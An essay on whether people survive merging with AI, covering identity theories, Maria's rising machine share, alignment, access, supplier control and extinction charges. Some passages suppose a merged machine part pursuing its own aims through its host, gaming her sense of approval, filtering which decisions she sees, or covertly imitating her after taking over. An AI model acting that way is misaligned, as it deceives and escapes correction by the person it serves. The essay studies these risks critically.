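Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design. Its products include "Human Calculator", for mathematical skill, and "Hive Mind", for experiencing the thoughts of loved ones (Library of Congress, 2025). Schneider asks how many a customer could buy and still be the same person. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt published in Nautilus, she warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

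Schneider mainly argues against "patternism", the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in her brain, whatever it runs on. Many advocates of merger hold this view. Schneider challenges it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still in the tube and still dying. The android has the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake, but they are two people with different futures. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man in the tube meets this requirement, so it gives the right answer, but it also rules out uploading as a way to survive. Goldwater discusses the same kind of case in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, but concludes instead that a mind could be uploaded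 only if it were an abstract thing, like a novel, and that there could then be as many instances of one person as there are copies of a book.

These arguments are stronger against copying than against merger. Someone who adds to her brain a little at a time, inside her own skull, continues to exist without a break, and there is never a second person who could claim to be her. Against this kind of merger, Schneider offers only the weaker warning that too many changes may result in a different person, and nobody has a principled way to say how many are too many.

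### What the theories of identity imply

The answer to who survives a merger depends largely on what one thinks a person is. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter.

| What makes someone the same person | Share who accepted or leaned towards it | Of those, called the trip survival | Called it death |
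|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| A living brain or body | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact, such as a soul | 12% | 33% | 47% |

People who think the teletransporter kills would presumably also doubt that anyone survives a merger once no brain is left, though the survey had no question about merger.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose a technician uploads a woman's mind to a computer, and this is as good for her as ordinary survival. If he also uploads it to a second computer, the uploads are two people, so they can't both be her, and neither has the better claim. She therefore no longer exists. But it seems absurd that a second successful upload should make the outcome as bad for her as death. Parfit concluded that we should care about the continuity of memories,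 intentions and character, which comes in degrees and can hold with more than one future person.

Weir thinks this leaves advocates of merger with a dilemma. They usually say that people should want to merge because they will personally escape death and enjoy what follows, which relies on the ordinary idea that identity is deep and all-or-nothing. But to explain how anyone could survive losing her brain, they say that a person is only a continuing pattern. If that is right, Weir argues, a person's own survival matters much less than she thought. If the ordinary idea is right, nobody knows which changes a person would survive. He doubts that a superintelligence could find out, because more computing power would not reveal facts that are independent of everything physical and psychological. On either view, he concludes, people should prefer modest enhancements.

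The claim that continuity deserves only modest concern is the weaker part of this argument. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compared Parfit to someone who loves cubes, learns that they are just solids with six square faces, and stops caring about them. Weir prefers the example of someone who prizes amethyst because she thinks it prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary quartz. He is right that she should care less about amethyst, because she valued it for a power it never had. But it is not obvious that people value their own future because they believe in something like a soul, since plenty of people who don't believe in souls are afraid of dying.

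### From 1 to 99.9 per cent

Suppose the machine share of Maria's thinking rises from 1 to 99.9 per cent. Surgeons could replace her brain with circuits of equal power, as in Dave's case, or they could leave her brain alone and attach a machine that keeps growing. In the second case, if the machine's share is *m*, the machine has *m*/(1 − *m*) times the processing power of her brain.

| Machine share | Brain left, if surgeons replace it | Machine's size, if it is added to a whole brain |
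|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | About a hundredth of a brain |
| 50% | 50% | 1 brain |
| 90% | 10% | 9 brains |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 brains |

If Maria is her living brain, replacement kills her somewhere between the first row and the last, though it isn't clear at which row. Addition never kills her, because her brain is still whole even when the machine share is 99.9 per cent. If she is a psychological pattern, exact replacement preserves her throughout, but addition may not, because it is meant to change how she thinks. So on either theory, the machine share doesn't settle whether she survives. Chalmers's main argument is also little help with addition, the kind of merger Kurzweil predicts, because it relies on circuits that leave behaviour exactly the same.

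If a machine is added to Maria's brain, the case for calling the whole Maria changes as the machine's share grows. At 1 per cent, the implant does sums and supplies names, but she makes the plans, and losing it would only inconvenience her. At 50 per cent, half of her remembering and planning happens in the machine. The whole is still plausibly Maria if both halves draw on the same memories and conflicts between them are settled by standards she already had. At 90 per cent, most of her ideas begin in the machine and her brain mainly supplies likes and dislikes, so whether the whole is still Maria depends on whether the machine is guided by these. At 99.9 per cent, her brain could die overnight and the whole would still be able to do almost everything it did the day before. Maria would have died on a bodily view of identity, but on a psychological view she might have survived, though only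 because the machine carried on her memories, attachments and intentions.

Gradual change guarantees less than it seems to. Chalmers says that a person probably survives a complete overhaul of her mind if each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. Suppose that each month leaves 95 per cent of Maria's original memories, habits and attachments in place. No month looks alarming, but after 100 months the share that remains is

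0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. A defender could point out that adults keep very little of what they were at three and are still the same people. That is a fair reply about survival. But nobody recommends growing up as a way to carry out the wishes of a three-year-old, whereas people do recommend merger as a way to keep human wishes in charge.

### Trust before joining

A machine that merges with a person's mind influences what she notices, remembers and wants. If its aims differ from hers, it can pursue them through her, and she may never object, because the thinking she would use to spot the problem runs partly on the machine. She therefore needs to know that its aims are acceptable before she merges with it. But people who could build a machine with acceptable aims, and verify that they had, would already have solved most of the alignment problem (giving AI systems the aims their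 makers intend), so merger cannot be the way to solve it.

This objection counts against Musk's and Altman's hope that merging with AI would protect people from it. It has little force against simple parts such as a memory implant, which need not have aims of its own, although its maker does. It also doesn't count against someone who wants to merge with an AI system that others have already shown to be safe, simply to avoid being left behind.

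As the machine part of a merged mind grows, the human part becomes less able to correct it. Suppose Maria's enlarged mind makes a million decisions a day and her brain can attend to a thousand. The machine part makes the other 99.9 per cent alone, and it also selects the thousand that reach her.

However, the smaller part of a merged mind could still be in control. The hypothalamus weighs about 4 grams, roughly 0.3 per cent of a human brain, yet it drives hunger and thirst. One proponent of merger, in *We have to Upgrade*, hopes that people might become something like the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, of a much larger machine cortex. But the human cortex has learned to get round older drives, for example with contraception and drugs that suppress appetite. A machine far cleverer than Maria's brain might similarly learn to produce her feeling of approval without doing anything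 she would approve of. Keeping a small human part in charge of a large machine is therefore still the alignment problem, even though the two are more closely connected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) challenged the assumption that enhancing humans must be an easier and safer road to superintelligence than building AI. In a passage that a blog reposted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), he considers scanning a person's brain into a computer and upgrading the copy. The computer would need far more power than the brain itself to copy every biological accident that affects thought, which suggests that the hardware for a powerful AI would arrive first. Elsewhere in the chapter he compares enhancement to turning a living bird into a jumbo jet by stages, each of which has to fly, without killing the bird or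 making it miserable, a harder task than building the jet from scratch.

The bird's comfort stands for the person's sanity and decency. Every upgrade would have to preserve both, in a brain that nobody designed for upgrading. Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found a form of enhancement that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

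He has since become more favourable to enhancement, but not to merger as a way of keeping up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It argues that enhanced people could compete with a superintelligence no better than cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could have competed with the Model T Ford. The website still recommends enhancement, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but it warns that AI researchers might be the first to benefit from any progress in decoding the brain. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) expects enhancements to keep people level with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. After that, the machine part would have improved so much, and the brain so little, that a human-AI cyborg would be "basically"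 an AI system. Enhancement would have to help earlier, by improving decisions such as how to align the first advanced systems. On this view, a full merger would have to wait until someone had solved the alignment problem.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, remarked of Neuralink that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere along the way. He was questioning why people should build the threat in the first place, though his remark doesn't show that merger would fail. Altman had already given his answer in 2017, when he wrote that progress towards superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped". But he ended the same essay with a call for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate well enough to manage a merger of the whole species, they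 might also be able to coordinate on delaying the machines that make it seem necessary.

### Could the machine part inherit human motives?

Advocates can reply that this assumes the machine part develops separately, when it could develop inside a person. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours more firmly than programming could, but calls this speculation. For example, a machine part might start as a small implant, learn for decades from one woman's choices, and never have a task apart from hers. It would have fewer chances to acquire other aims than a system that a company trains for millions of customers.

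Some human motives are unsafe. A participant in *A minor point about instrumental convergence*, an online discussion, argues that a superintelligence that began as a copy of a human brain need not end up with alien values. Another replies that humans, too, seek power and resources, and sometimes behave very badly to get them. Vinge had the same worry about an elite with amplified intelligence. A machine part that faithfully inherited its owner's ambition could make her more dangerous to everyone else.

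A second difficulty is that a system learns a person's motives from choices she has already faced. Two sets of motives can agree on all of those choices and differ on new ones, which a mind growing a thousandfold would meet constantly. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, an essay in favour of implants, concedes that an implant might take over someone's brain and mimic her. Her friends would notice nothing, and the longer the implant had learned from her, the better its imitation would be. Growing the added part around one person may improve the odds that it shares her motives, but she would still need a way to check before giving it control.

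### Access, pressure and control

Even a safe merger could be unfair. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology), asks in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) who will own the computers that digital minds run on and who will be allowed to join. Torres predicts that billionaires would keep almost everyone else out, citing their gated communities and bunkers. Those examples are weak evidence of how billionaires would run their businesses. Companies usually earn more from a billion customers than from a few thousand, which is why phones spread so widely. A more likely inequality is that most people could afford some machine thinking while the rich bought far more of it. Those who joined first could also use their advantage to set the terms for everyone who joined later.

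People who would rather not merge might have little real choice. Suppose ten lawyers have equal chances of one promotion. If one merges and her chance rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the other nine are left with less than 6 per cent each. If all ten merge, they have all had brain surgery and each is back to a 10 per cent chance, though their clients may benefit from cleverer lawyers. A legislature could forbid employers to ask who has merged, much as a 2008 US law restricts their use of genetic information, but it could not stop them from noticing who did better work.

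The company that runs the machine part would have power over those who did join. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2010, surgeons implanted an experimental device in Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, to warn her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that it was part of her. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to buy the device but had to have it removed, and she grieved for it. The device only gave warnings, so its share of her thinking was tiny. If Maria's supplier failed when the machine did 99.9 per cent of her thinking, almost everything she had become would stop.

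A supplier that stayed in business could raise its prices, read Maria's thoughts, or send an update that changed what she wanted. Ordinary customers can complain or switch, but Maria would lose most of her memory by switching, and an update to her motives might leave her content with the change. Courts have begun to deal with an early form of this problem. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset. That helps protect the record of someone's thoughts, but a merged person would also need rights to keep the machine running and to refuse changes to it, and both would have to bind the company's successors and creditors.

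### The charge of extinction

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the harshest accusation against merger, that its best outcome is human extinction. It argues that if everyone became software, no members of *Homo sapiens* would remain, so Altman's choice between dying out and merging is a choice between two ways of going extinct. The article calls him a "pro-extinctionist". Torres likewise argues that uploaded minds would be a new species of "digital posthumans" that have no bodies, never age, and share memories at will.

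The charge fits uploading better than it fits merger in general. Altman's essay also allows for merging through brain electrodes or friendship with a chatbot, and a person who did either would still be human. He told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, but he called that the "full-on-crazy version". Truthdig also claims that, according to Altman, AI and digital people would enslave those who refused to merge. In the passage it quotes, he predicts conflict between humans and AI if no merge happens at all, and doesn't mention people who decline to join one.

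Transhumanists can accept the biology and deny that anyone has lost anything. Species change into other species, and every generation gives way to its children. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and that people might be satisfied if parts of themselves lived on and flourished in someone else. He did not develop the point, but a transhumanist could extend it from persons to the species and say that humanity loses nothing important if its descendants care about what we cared about. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without anyone dying, if the psychological view is correct and everyone chose gradual uploading.

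This reply is strong if its conditions hold. The descendants would have to be conscious, which Chalmers's argument makes plausible but doesn't prove. They would also have to actually share our values, not just claim to. Calling the machines our descendants doesn't ensure either. Even then, the reply applies only to people who chose to change. Someone who wants to live as a biological human and have biological grandchildren loses what she wanted if merged minds take the land and energy her family depends on, even if those minds have excellent values.
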